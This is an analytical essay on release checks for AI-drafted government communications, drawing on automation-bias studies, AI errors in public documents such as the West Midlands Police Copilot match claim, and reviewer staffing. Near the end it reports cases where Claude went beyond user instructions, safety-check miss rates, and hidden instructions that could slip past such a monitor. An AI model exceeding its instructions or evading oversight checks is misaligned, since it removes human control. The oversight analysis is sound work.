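As a general warning about accuracy, the researchers showed doctors in the treatment group how well ChatGPT had scored on a benchmark. They also showed these doctors a rating and a red, amber or green light for each case, derived from the judgments of three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning than the control group, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

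The trial combined two aids, so it can't show which of them helped. It also flagged whole recommendations, and marking individual sentences might work differently. Reviewers might read the marked sentences closely and skim the rest. Software could not have highlighted the postal deadline missing from the benefits email, because there was no sentence to mark.

#### Writing one's own answer first

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is one of several methods that psychologists call cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier experiments found such methods reduce overreliance. A reviewer could read the memo before the draft email and note who is affected, what they must do and by when. A reviewer who had written "post: April 24" would be likely to notice that the email has no postal deadline.

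People who reach a correct answer on their own may still abandon it after seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it appeared to make them more severe. The share of wrong AI estimates that the experts accepted would be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was correct.

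Making reviewers answer questions about a draft has produced weaker results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan and a draft by an AI model, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the five. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say how the outcome would change if a step were different, and a third had to do both. A control group answered no questions.

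People who examined assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who examined assumptions were less likely than the control group to judge drafts accurately. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. An agency should be wary of adding compulsory questions to its approval page based on this evidence.

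#### A second reviewer

A second reader can find errors that the first one accepted. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom study in which creators used an AI tool to turn articles into short videos, which an editor then checked. The editor and the creators traced 11 of 15 major errors to the AI tool, and the creators had filmed the videos with those errors in them. The study did not measure how many errors the editor missed.

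*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a health department's internal control office in Brazil where the responsible employee reviews each AI-assisted document and the head of the unit then validates it. The paper does not test how many errors this procedure catches.

If two reviewers each catch 70% of faulty drafts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The real gain from a second reviewer is probably smaller, because both are likely to miss the same difficult errors. The second may also read less carefully after seeing that the first approved the draft. Spatola found that human expertise influences people's judgments more strongly than algorithmic expertise, so a colleague's approval could be harder to question than the agent's text. It would therefore be sensible to hide the first decision until the second reviewer has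 decided, and to give the two reviewers different jobs, such as checking the draft against the rules and checking the names and links.

#### Pay, effort and attitude

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they ranked in the top 10% for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but many participants may already have been doing their best.

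The researchers also required some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. For an agency, sending a faulty notice is often worse than delaying a good one, so the approval page should let a reviewer reject a draft with a short reason, without having to rewrite it.

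In the experiment, people with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors. This was one of the clearest patterns, but it does not prove that the attitude caused the misses. An office might still hesitate to make its most enthusiastic AI user the only reviewer.

### Four errors that reached the public

On May 22, 2025, the White House published a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies cited in the report did not appear to exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as lead author of one of them, but she said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version the same day. It did not say whether anyone had used AI, but The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's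 software in the web addresses of some citations.

In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild" and the larger gusts missing "Whata Bod", just to the south, but neither town exists. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed a local office had used AI to make the base map. The previous November, the agency's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo, although the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

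In May 2026 officials in DeKalb County, Georgia, sent news organizations a map of recent suspected arsons. It had roads in the wrong places and a street name in distorted letters. The county would not say whether AI had produced the map. The interim fire chief, Melvin Carter, thought somebody had taken it from Google, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Two experts said the mistakes were typical of AI but could not be certain that AI had made the map.

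In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. He published it to draw attention to the risk in his county. "It did what he wanted it to do," said Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama, but it was meteorologically wrong (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*).

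| Material | What officials checked before release | Who found or raised the error | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA health report | Unknown | Reporters at NOTUS | Seven days |
| Weather Service map | Unknown | Unclear; The Washington Post asked about it on the day the post came down | About two days, from Saturday to Monday |
| DeKalb County fire map | Unknown, except that the county's mapping team had no part in it | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Unclear; the county issued a new map after the newspaper asked |
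| Alabama storm graphic | Unknown | A meteorologist, who told Myers | Unknown |

In all four cases a person or office released the material, but it is not known whether anyone checked it against a source first. The cases could therefore be examples of automation bias, or of nobody checking at all. They also can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch errors, because the public seldom hears about errors that were caught.

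The five steps would probably have exposed most of these errors. Anybody who looked up "Whata Bod" in an atlas would have found that it didn't exist, and the county's mapping team could have spotted the misplaced roads. The storm graphic would have been harder to check, because the emergency manager may not have known enough meteorology to see what was wrong with it. He would have had to ask a forecaster before publishing it.

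Anyone with enough time could have found the false citations in the health report by looking them up. The report had more than 500 citations, so checking them all at two minutes each would have taken one person about 17 hours.

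## Material that goes to senior officials

Journalists could find the false citations in the US health report because anyone could download it. Outsiders can't check a minister's briefing this way, and most of the few people who read it work for the minister.

Briefings are often summaries of summaries. An analyst turns a folder of material into four pages, and someone else condenses those into one. References and words like "apparently" are easy to cut because the page reads better without them. Each reader assumes that someone earlier has checked the facts. That is usually sensible, since a minister can't phone every source, but it fails if the first person to summarize the material was relying on an AI agent.

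### One false claim in three documents

Suppose the minister has to decide whether to end renewals by post. An analyst asks an AI agent whether any other region has done so. The agent finds and misreads a news story about Northfield, a region that closed a mail-sorting office in 2024.

| Document | What the reader sees | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's search result | "Northfield appears to have ended postal renewals in 2024. I found no reports of a fall in renewals." A link to the news story follows. | Nothing yet |
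| The analyst's note | "Northfield ended postal renewals in 2024, with no fall in renewals (desk research)." | The link, the doubt and the AI origin |
| The decision memo | "Experience elsewhere suggests that ending postal renewals does not reduce take-up." | The name of the region, and the fact that there was only one |

The analyst's note leaves out that the information came from an AI. "Desk research" is true, but it could equally describe reading Northfield's annual reports. The analyst also changed "I found no reports of a fall" to "no fall", which is a much stronger claim. A careful reader of the note could still phone Northfield to check, but the minister's staff see only the memo and wouldn't know whom to phone.

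The agent in this example had draft-only access and sent nothing. The false claim bypassed the release check because the analyst typed it into a note. For briefings, the check therefore has to apply when a claim enters a document meant for a senior reader, whoever typed it.

The mistake can also come to look better supported later. If the memo goes into a shared folder, another agent may cite it as the department's own evidence. An analyst who then searches for a second source will find what appears to be one, although it only repeats the memo.

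### The match that never took place

Something similar happened at West Midlands Police, which covers the English city of Birmingham. On November 6, 2025, the local football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group had decided on police advice to exclude Maccabi's fans. The prime minister publicly called this the wrong decision.

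The police told the advisory group in a written report that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. There was no such match; West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told Members of Parliament in evidence quoted in Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job*.

In a letter of January 15, the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), explained how the claim got into the report for the advisory group. He wrote that the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, on September 5 to research Maccabi's last match in the UK. In British policing, a "gold" commander sets the strategy for a large operation and a "silver" commander writes the tactical plan. The silver commander received the result by email the same day, and it went into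 the silver plan. The intelligence manager presented it at the first gold meeting on September 17. It then appeared in the report for the advisory group, dated October 23, 48 days after the search.

The police had checked a better source before searching the web. At a hearing on January 6, recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford said an officer had searched the system that football officers use across the country and found nothing relevant. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the system held no information on Maccabi playing in Britain. He said the club had played there, but nobody had recorded any incidents. The MP Paul Kohler asked, "Is that not your answer?" The lack of recorded incidents was mildly reassuring evidence about the fans, but it looked like a gap that a web search could fill.

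Lord Mann said that if Maccabi's fans had been in London two years earlier, he would have expected someone to ask the Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved. Anyone who phoned the force would have learned that there had been no match.

### How much the false claims mattered

The invented match probably did little to bring about the ban. Cooke (2026) reviewed recordings of the police briefings for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interim letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary. When those at the gold meeting heard about the match in September, the force was still planning to admit the fans. The advisory group made its decision on October 16 and was told about the match only in the written report for its October 24 meeting.

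The report mattered to whether the ban stayed in place. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for their evidence in writing and said the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The chair wanted information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group might place on it. Cooke found at least eight inaccuracies in what the police supplied.

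Some of the other AI-sourced claims were more damaging than the one about the match. The police's view of the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax, was the "tipping point" in their thinking, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated these claims to the advisory group and to Parliament. A police letter to the group's chair on October 10, six days before the decision, also contained some AI-sourced information, though the committee did not specify which claims in it came from the AI search.

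One claim in that letter was that people had ended up in the river. In the later report, the police said Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public" in. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had gone into a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, and a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

People also introduced errors without any known help from AI. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam. The figure was about 2,000 in the West Midlands force's records and 5,000 over several days in its report. Guildford told MPs that the 5,000 figure was a professional assumption. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but about a match in Paris. A release check that covered only AI-generated claims would have missed this error.

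Nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch police said in their video meeting with the force on October 1, because the West Midlands officer took handwritten notes, typed them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have validated such material, but some of the information in the report never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the police's case. That seems a better explanation for the ban than the use of Copilot, although an assistant that supplies plausible details on request makes it easier to find support for an existing belief.

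### What the chief constable told Parliament

By the time MPs asked where the match had come from, even the head of the force did not know. On December 1, 2025, Guildford told them that it resulted from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had done an AI search. He had already had to look into the evidence, because the policing minister had asked him to clarify where the intelligence came from. Her letter, *Policing Minister to CC Craig Guildford* (Jones, 2025), thanks him for replying on November 28.

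Guildford was firmer at the January hearing. "We do not use AI," he said, and said an officer had googled the match. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

Three days later, the West Midlands police chief learned that his answer had been wrong. In a letter published on January 14 and reproduced in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026), he told the committee that the match had come from Copilot, apologized, and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer. The intelligence manager had searched in Copilot and a football officer had searched in Google, which may explain why the chief's advisers told him about the wrong search.

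The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticized how he had prepared. MPs had asked him specifically about AI in December, and people inside the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by January 6, yet he gave another wrong answer when he returned. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Guildford retired on January 16 (*British police force chief behind decision to ban Maccabi fans*, Associated Press story in the Lethbridge Herald, 2026). In August the IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced an investigation into him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure enough scrutiny of the report. The watchdog stresses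 that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

The evidence suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorized, and someone who uses a forbidden tool has a good reason not to label the result. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, which should reduce such searches but could make the remaining ones harder to discover. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate instead recommended in its final report that chief constables set up robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence, and that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the material.

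### Intelligence made without human hands

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images and other location data, labels its machine-made products. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described a template that goes around each one and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could ask further questions.

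The template also has a matrix that shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Software fills in these details from information included with the product, so the label can only be as accurate as that information. The agency declined to release a picture of the template or its full wording.

Demand helps explain why the agency releases some products untouched by humans. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Sym*, Whitworth (2025) described a nearly eightfold increase in key publication rates over three years while discussing products with cabinet-level readers. Markham, an NGA official quoted in ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, wants to cut the time needed to get some information to analysts from hours to minutes.

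A person does not necessarily check each product, though Whitworth said someone may need to double-check those for targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation. The agency also tests the models behind its products. In 2024 it was piloting a scheme to accredit models against common standards for accuracy, precision and location errors, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. NGA says on its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page that it is improving its models to match or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

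Since Whitworth described the label, the agency does not appear to have published how often its machine-generated products are wrong or what share of them a person checks. Its approach is easier to defend for images than it would be for briefings. If a model counts aircraft on a runway, an analyst can count them too and calculate an error rate. There is no comparable test for the open-ended questions analysts put to a language model.

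Older rules also apply to analysts at US intelligence agencies. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires them to cite the sources behind the important information in finished analysis and to describe what affects each source's quality and credibility. Directive 203, a companion on analytic standards, requires them to explain their uncertainty and to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments.

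The NGA's label shows a senior reader how much of the work a machine did, while a citation under Directive 206 shows where a particular claim came from and how far to trust it. If the West Midlands report had carried only a note that the police had used AI, the advisory group would not have known which of its eight or nine pages to doubt. A citation for the West Ham match would have been more useful, because anyone looking for a match report would have found that West Ham had played Olympiacos. But an author could satisfy a careless reader by citing "Copilot search, September 5", so somebody still has to insist on a source outside the AI system.

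### Four design choices

#### No direct messages from agents to senior officials

An agent should have no way to email, message or send calendar invitations to a minister or agency head. Its output should go to the policy official who asked for it. The rule also has to cover AI tools used by the recipient's office. If the minister's office uses an AI assistant to cut each briefing to five bullet points, the minister reads a summary that nobody has reviewed, even though the briefing itself was reviewed. The assistant may well drop the word "unconfirmed" to save space. The briefing's author should also write the short version, and the office should use that one.

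#### A named official who vouches for the content

The person who writes a note to a minister releases it. For a briefing, vouching should mean that this person has opened the source for every claim the recommendation depends on, or has spoken to the colleague who did. A more senior person's signature is a poor substitute. In *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, the MP Valerie Vaz records that the home secretary, asked who had signed off the West Midlands decision, replied that the final decision on the police recommendation was the chief constable's. The recommendation had the chief constable's name behind it, but he did not know where some of the evidence had come from.

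The official should be able to vouch for part of a document. A note such as "I have checked claims 1 to 6; claim 7 is from an AI search and I could not confirm it" is more useful than a signature on all seven. It also allows a briefing to reach senior officials on time when a claim is still unconfirmed.

#### Source links and AI labels that survive copying

The label should be part of the sentence that makes the claim, as in "According to an unconfirmed AI search, Northfield ended postal renewals in 2024 [claim 7]." A label in a banner at the top of the page or in the file's metadata is lost when someone copies a sentence from the middle of the page or reads it aloud. The gold meeting learned of the West Ham match from material that was read aloud. Someone can still delete a label from the sentence, but they have to do it deliberately.

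The claim number refers to an entry in a shared list, which contains the link, a saved copy of the source page, the question the analyst put to the agent, and the name of anyone who has checked the answer. The number stays with the claim through every later summary. If the decision memo refers to "experience elsewhere [claim 7]", the minister's staff can find out in a few seconds that the claim is about Northfield and that nobody has phoned Northfield to check it.

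An analyst should remove the AI label from a claim only after confirming the claim in a source outside the AI system, and should then cite that source. The British inspectorate instead recommends that safety advisory groups declare every use of AI. A general declaration is worth keeping in the file for investigators. But if every briefing carries one because an agent helped with the wording, senior readers will soon stop noticing it, so the visible label is best kept for claims that nobody has confirmed.

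The author should also check who may see the sources. The West Midlands report contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have removed before giving it to the advisory group, and somebody then leaked the report to the media.

#### A separate route for urgent alerts

If the payment system rejects 4,000 housing allowance payments at 3 a.m., the agency head may need to know before a policy official is awake to check a briefing. Warnings leave the least time for a check, but they are also among the cases where Whitworth thought a person might need to make one.

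The agency can restrict what alerts do. An agent watching the system may choose from a short list of alerts that officials have approved in advance, but it cannot write its own. Ordinary software adds the number of failed payments and a link to the system's log, then sends the alert to a duty officer. The officer looks at the log and calls the agency head. If the officer does not respond within 15 minutes, the software sends the same alert to the agency head, marked "automatic: nobody has checked this". The alert does not explain the failure or recommend a response. It only prompts a senior person to check the system, so a false alarm does little more than wake them unnecessarily.

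### Delay, and staff who filter

If a decision memo has 15 important claims and each takes five minutes to check, the author needs another 75 minutes. Claims that require a phone call may take days. A minister who asks at four o'clock for advice for a five o'clock meeting will get either fewer claims or more unconfirmed ones. An agency that adopts the gate loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

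A second, less visible problem is that the people who vouch for a briefing also decide what goes into it, and they can justify leaving out an inconvenient finding by saying they could not confirm it. In the West Midlands case, the force consulted police in the Netherlands, where there had been violence. The home secretary told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the force did not consult police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. Checking every claim in the report would have removed the false ones but not added the evidence from those three countries.

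An agent that wrote directly to the minister might have included them, which is an argument for letting leaders see unfiltered output, but it might equally have invented a riot in Athens. A better compromise is to let senior officials open the agent's original search results whenever they want, clearly marked as unchecked, and to keep a list of the claims staff left out and why. The minister will rarely read the list, but officials who know the minister can read it have to give a reason for each omission.

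## Staffing the gate and deciding when to relax it

An AI agent can write a reply in seconds, so the number of messages an office can send through a release gate depends on how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each draft.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefits agent also drafts replies to claimants' emails. All the numbers here are illustrative. The agent writes 400 drafts a day, and its draft error rate is 2%, which means that eight drafts a day contain an error serious enough to block release. A reviewer spends six minutes on each draft and has six hours a day for the work, after meetings and breaks. Two formulas give the staffing and the result:

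```
reviewers = drafts per day × minutes per draft ÷ (60 × hours per reviewer)
faulty replies sent = drafts per day × draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)
```

| | Six minutes per draft | Two minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 40 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 7 (6.7 rounded up) | 3 (2.2 rounded up) |
| Assumed catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Faulty drafts stopped | 5.6 of 8 | 3.2 of 8 |
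| Faulty replies sent | 2.4 of 8 | 4.8 of 8 |

The catch rates are guesses. Measured rates varied widely with the type of error in the experiments on reviewing, and an office can't know how much haste lowers its own rate until it measures the effect.

Over 250 working days, the slower review lets through 600 faulty replies and the faster one 1,200. The four extra reviewers on the slower review therefore stop another 600 a year, or 150 each. They may be worth their cost if most of those errors are wrong deadlines, but not if most are wrong opening hours.

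Improving the drafts could achieve as much as hiring. If the office cut the draft error rate from 2% to 1%, three people spending two minutes on each reply would let through 2.4 faulty replies a day, the same number as seven careful reviewers at the 2% rate. Giving the agent an up-to-date list of deadlines might cost much less than four more salaries.

Seven reviewers are also too few. If they send back 10% of drafts and also have to read the agent's new versions, the team has about 444 drafts to review each day. Reviewing them takes about 44 hours, and seven people have only 42. The office needs eight reviewers at work every day, and more on the payroll to cover holidays and illness.

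### Why queues grow near full capacity

Even without any redrafting, seven reviewers who together can read 420 drafts a day and receive 400 are busy 95% of the time, which leaves almost no room to recover from a setback. If one reviewer is ill for a week, the other six can read only 360 drafts a day, so the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 200 by Friday. When the seventh reviewer returns, the team can clear only 20 old drafts a day, so the backlog lasts another two weeks.

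Queues also form when nobody is ill, because drafts arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to read at 10 a.m. can't save that time for a rush at 11. The busier the reviewer is on average, the less spare time there is to clear a rush before the next one. For a single reviewer, a standard formula gives the average wait before a draft is opened, assuming that drafts arrive at random and vary in length:

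```
average wait = review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)
```

With six-minute reviews, the average wait for a single reviewer is 24 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 54 minutes at 90% and 114 minutes at 95%. Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, because each draft goes to whoever is free first. Under the same assumptions, the average wait is about 15 minutes with seven reviewers and two to three minutes with eight.

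These averages don't hold if the agent works in bursts. If it submits all 400 drafts at 9 a.m., the last one waits nearly six hours. The office can avoid this by having the agent write throughout the day and reviewing the drafts with the nearest deadlines first.

Reviewers who see a long queue may start reading faster. They then catch a smaller share of errors, but the manager may not notice because the wait stays short. To prevent this, the office can have software pause the agent when too many drafts are waiting. A limit of 70 drafts would be an hour's work for seven reviewers. Some claimants would wait longer for a reply, but the office would know that it was short of staff.

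### Approval habits

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people handle repeated approval requests comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

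A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of drafts. A reviewer who catches 70% of the faulty ones would approve 98.6%, and one who catches 40% would approve 99.2%. A manager who watched only the approval rate could hardly tell these reviewers apart.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives a more direct measure. The testers did programming work in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

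In the worked example, the seven reviewers each read 57 drafts a day, and the three each read 133. If the same decline occurred in a benefits office, all of them would reach the low point before the end of the day. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to get past 50 requests.

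There are other reasons not to apply the 13.6% to an agency. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. The requests interrupted another task, whereas an agency reviewer's task is to check drafts. A reviewer also has a memo to compare with the draft, and may have to answer for the result. Other differences make errors harder for an agency reviewer to catch. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong deadline looks like any other date. The study supports the concern that people stop paying attention when nearly every request is harmless, but it can't predict any agency's catch rate.

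Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stress the weakness of manual approval, because it was introducing an automatic check as a replacement. The company says teams using the check produce about 25% more code changes.

The company also reports that when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Part of the gap probably reflects taste, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. But the gap also suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. An agency could therefore have officials spend an hour on the standard wording for 5,000 letters instead of a few seconds on each letter.

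### The dispute among US officials

At an October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture called this "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He said an agency should let agents run without a person only if it has a good framework for managing risk, has analyzed its networks and keeps a well-isolated zone within them. He also called for more regulation of AI.

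Rojas is right about the cost. Seven full-time reviewers for one agent is more than many offices can afford, and a rule they can't staff will lead to two-minute reviews or worse. But his proposed safeguards suit computer networks better than official messages. The continuous monitoring he favors shows an agency what an agent has already done. Staff can often restore a network's old settings, but they can't recall an email.

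FedScoop reports that Phogat compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, which leaves the adult responsible for what happens. According to MeriTalk, he also wanted agencies to have clear policies and define their workflows before deploying it. An agency is responsible for its notices however few staff it has, so the budget cuts don't weaken his argument, but an office with three reviewers can't use it to decide how to handle 400 drafts.

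In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, argues for running some AI processes without a person in the loop. If a person stays in, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor." His example is the agency that regulates trucking and bus companies, which handles about 500,000 inspections a year. Officials think that many fraudulent companies escape these inspections. Agents could speed up the process by asking companies for documents.

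A request for documents is an official communication, so his example is relevant to the release gate. If an agent sent one request for each inspection, and each took six minutes to review, the agency would need 34 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive but possible, though probably unnecessary, because the requests could be nearly identical. An official could approve the standard wording once and individually review only requests that threaten a penalty. Saini's own proposal is fairly modest. He spoke of handing over "benign decisions" and said that the government has to be able to explain why it made a decision.

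At the same event, Melody Bell, who runs a business center for the Energy Department's environmental cleanup program, said, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation." Taken literally, this is compatible with Saini's plan, because a person who approves the wording of a letter is still involved. It rightly rules out a system in which an agent writes and sends its own text with nobody responsible for it.

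The four officials were discussing AI in general, and none of them proposed a rule for publishing. Much of their disagreement disappears once an agency separates messages that need individual release from those that don't by asking, for example, whether it can undo a message and whether the message has legal effect. The remaining dispute is about money, and it arises when more messages need careful reading than the staff can read. The agency can then hire more reviewers or have the agent write less. Sending the messages unread saves the agency money but leaves the recipients to deal with the errors.

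### Alternatives to reading every draft

Suppose the benefits office can afford only three reviewers. In a day they can read all 400 drafts at two minutes each, or 180 drafts at six minutes each. If they choose the 180 at random, they stop 2.5 of the eight faulty drafts, compared with 3.2 if they read everything quickly. Reading 180 drafts carefully stops more only if those drafts include more than 57% of the faulty ones (0.4 ÷ 0.7). How well an alternative to full review works therefore depends mostly on how well an office can predict which drafts will contain errors.

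#### Approved templates

Suppose 240 of the 400 emails contain routine questions, such as when the next payment is due or where to find a form. Officials can approve standard answers to these in advance, as they do for appointment reminders. Reviewing the other 160 replies at six minutes each takes 16 hours, so three people can do it without hurrying.

Templates stop the agent from inventing facts in routine replies, but someone or something still has to choose the right template for each email. If the agent chooses, it may send the online deadline to someone who renews by post. The list of templates should therefore contain only answers that do little harm if they reach the wrong person. A subject expert should also reread the templates whenever a rule changes.

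#### Sampling

A reviewer could read a random 40 of the 400 drafts in four hours. If the reviewer caught 70% of the faulty drafts in that sample, about 7.4 of the eight faulty drafts would still go out on average, so sampling gives the public almost no protection.

Sampling is still useful for noticing changes in the error rate. At a 2% draft error rate, the reviewer would find about three faulty drafts in a five-day week. If the rate rose to 6%, perhaps because a new version of the model misapplied the rules, they would find about eight. An office that has stopped reviewing a type of message should keep sampling it to catch such a rise.

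#### Delayed sending with a veto

The publishing service could hold each reply for two hours and then send it unless a reviewer objected. This keeps replies moving, but it counts a draft as approved even if nobody has read it. If the three reviewers read carefully in the order the drafts arrive, they get through 180, and the other 220 go out unread. If two reviewers are ill, 340 go out unread, so the public is less protected when the office is under strain.

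A delay with a veto allows a message to go out without anyone having released it, so it is not a release gate. It suits messages that do more harm by being late than by being slightly wrong, such as a notice that an office will close early because of snow. It can also add some protection to messages that would otherwise go out immediately.

#### Automatic release of low-risk messages

Software could also judge each draft, send the harmless ones and pass the rest to a person. Anthropic describes a roughly similar automatic check in Claude Code, with three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. A second model checks everything else and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

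In the experiment with the paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check missed. The check did less well on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17%, though this figure is rough because there were only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

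The check has two stages. The first, which is quick and cautious, missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reconsiders the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. An agency could replace the second stage with a human reviewer. If the first-stage rates carried over to the benefits office, software would flag about 41 of the 400 drafts, including 7.5 of the eight faulty ones. One reviewer could read those 41 carefully in about four hours. In total, 2.8 faulty replies a day would still get through, nearly as few as if seven people read everything.

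This is the strongest case for relaxing the gate, but the rates probably would not carry over. Deleting a database looks dangerous, but a wrong date such as "April 30" looks as harmless as the right one. Software could find the error only by comparing the draft with the memo, and it could not do that if the memo doesn't cover the point. An outsider could also write hidden instructions designed to get past the check. Before relying on the software, the office would have to test it on the office's past drafts, including faulty ones. Anthropic says that the check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

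The table compares the options for the 400 daily drafts.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Faulty replies sent, of 8 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of every draft | 40 hours | 2.4 | Needs at least seven people |
| Quick review of every draft | 13.3 hours | 4.8 | Reviewers miss most errors |
| Templates for 240 replies, careful review of 160 | 16 hours | About 1, plus any wrongly chosen templates | An error in a template reaches everyone who gets it |
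| Random sample of 40 | 4 hours | 7.4 | Measures errors but stops very few |
| Two-hour delay with a veto, three reviewers | 18 hours | 5.5 | Silence counts as approval |
| Automatic release after software screening | About 4 hours | 2.8, if the rates from coding carried over | Software may not recognize a wrong fact |

For most offices, templates are the best place to start because they save the most work for the least risk and leave reviewers enough time to read the remaining drafts properly.

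### When to relax the gate, and when to restore it

An office should relax the gate for one type of message at a time, because an agent's good record with appointment reminders is not evidence that it will write denial letters correctly. It should relax the gate only for types of message where an error would do little harm.

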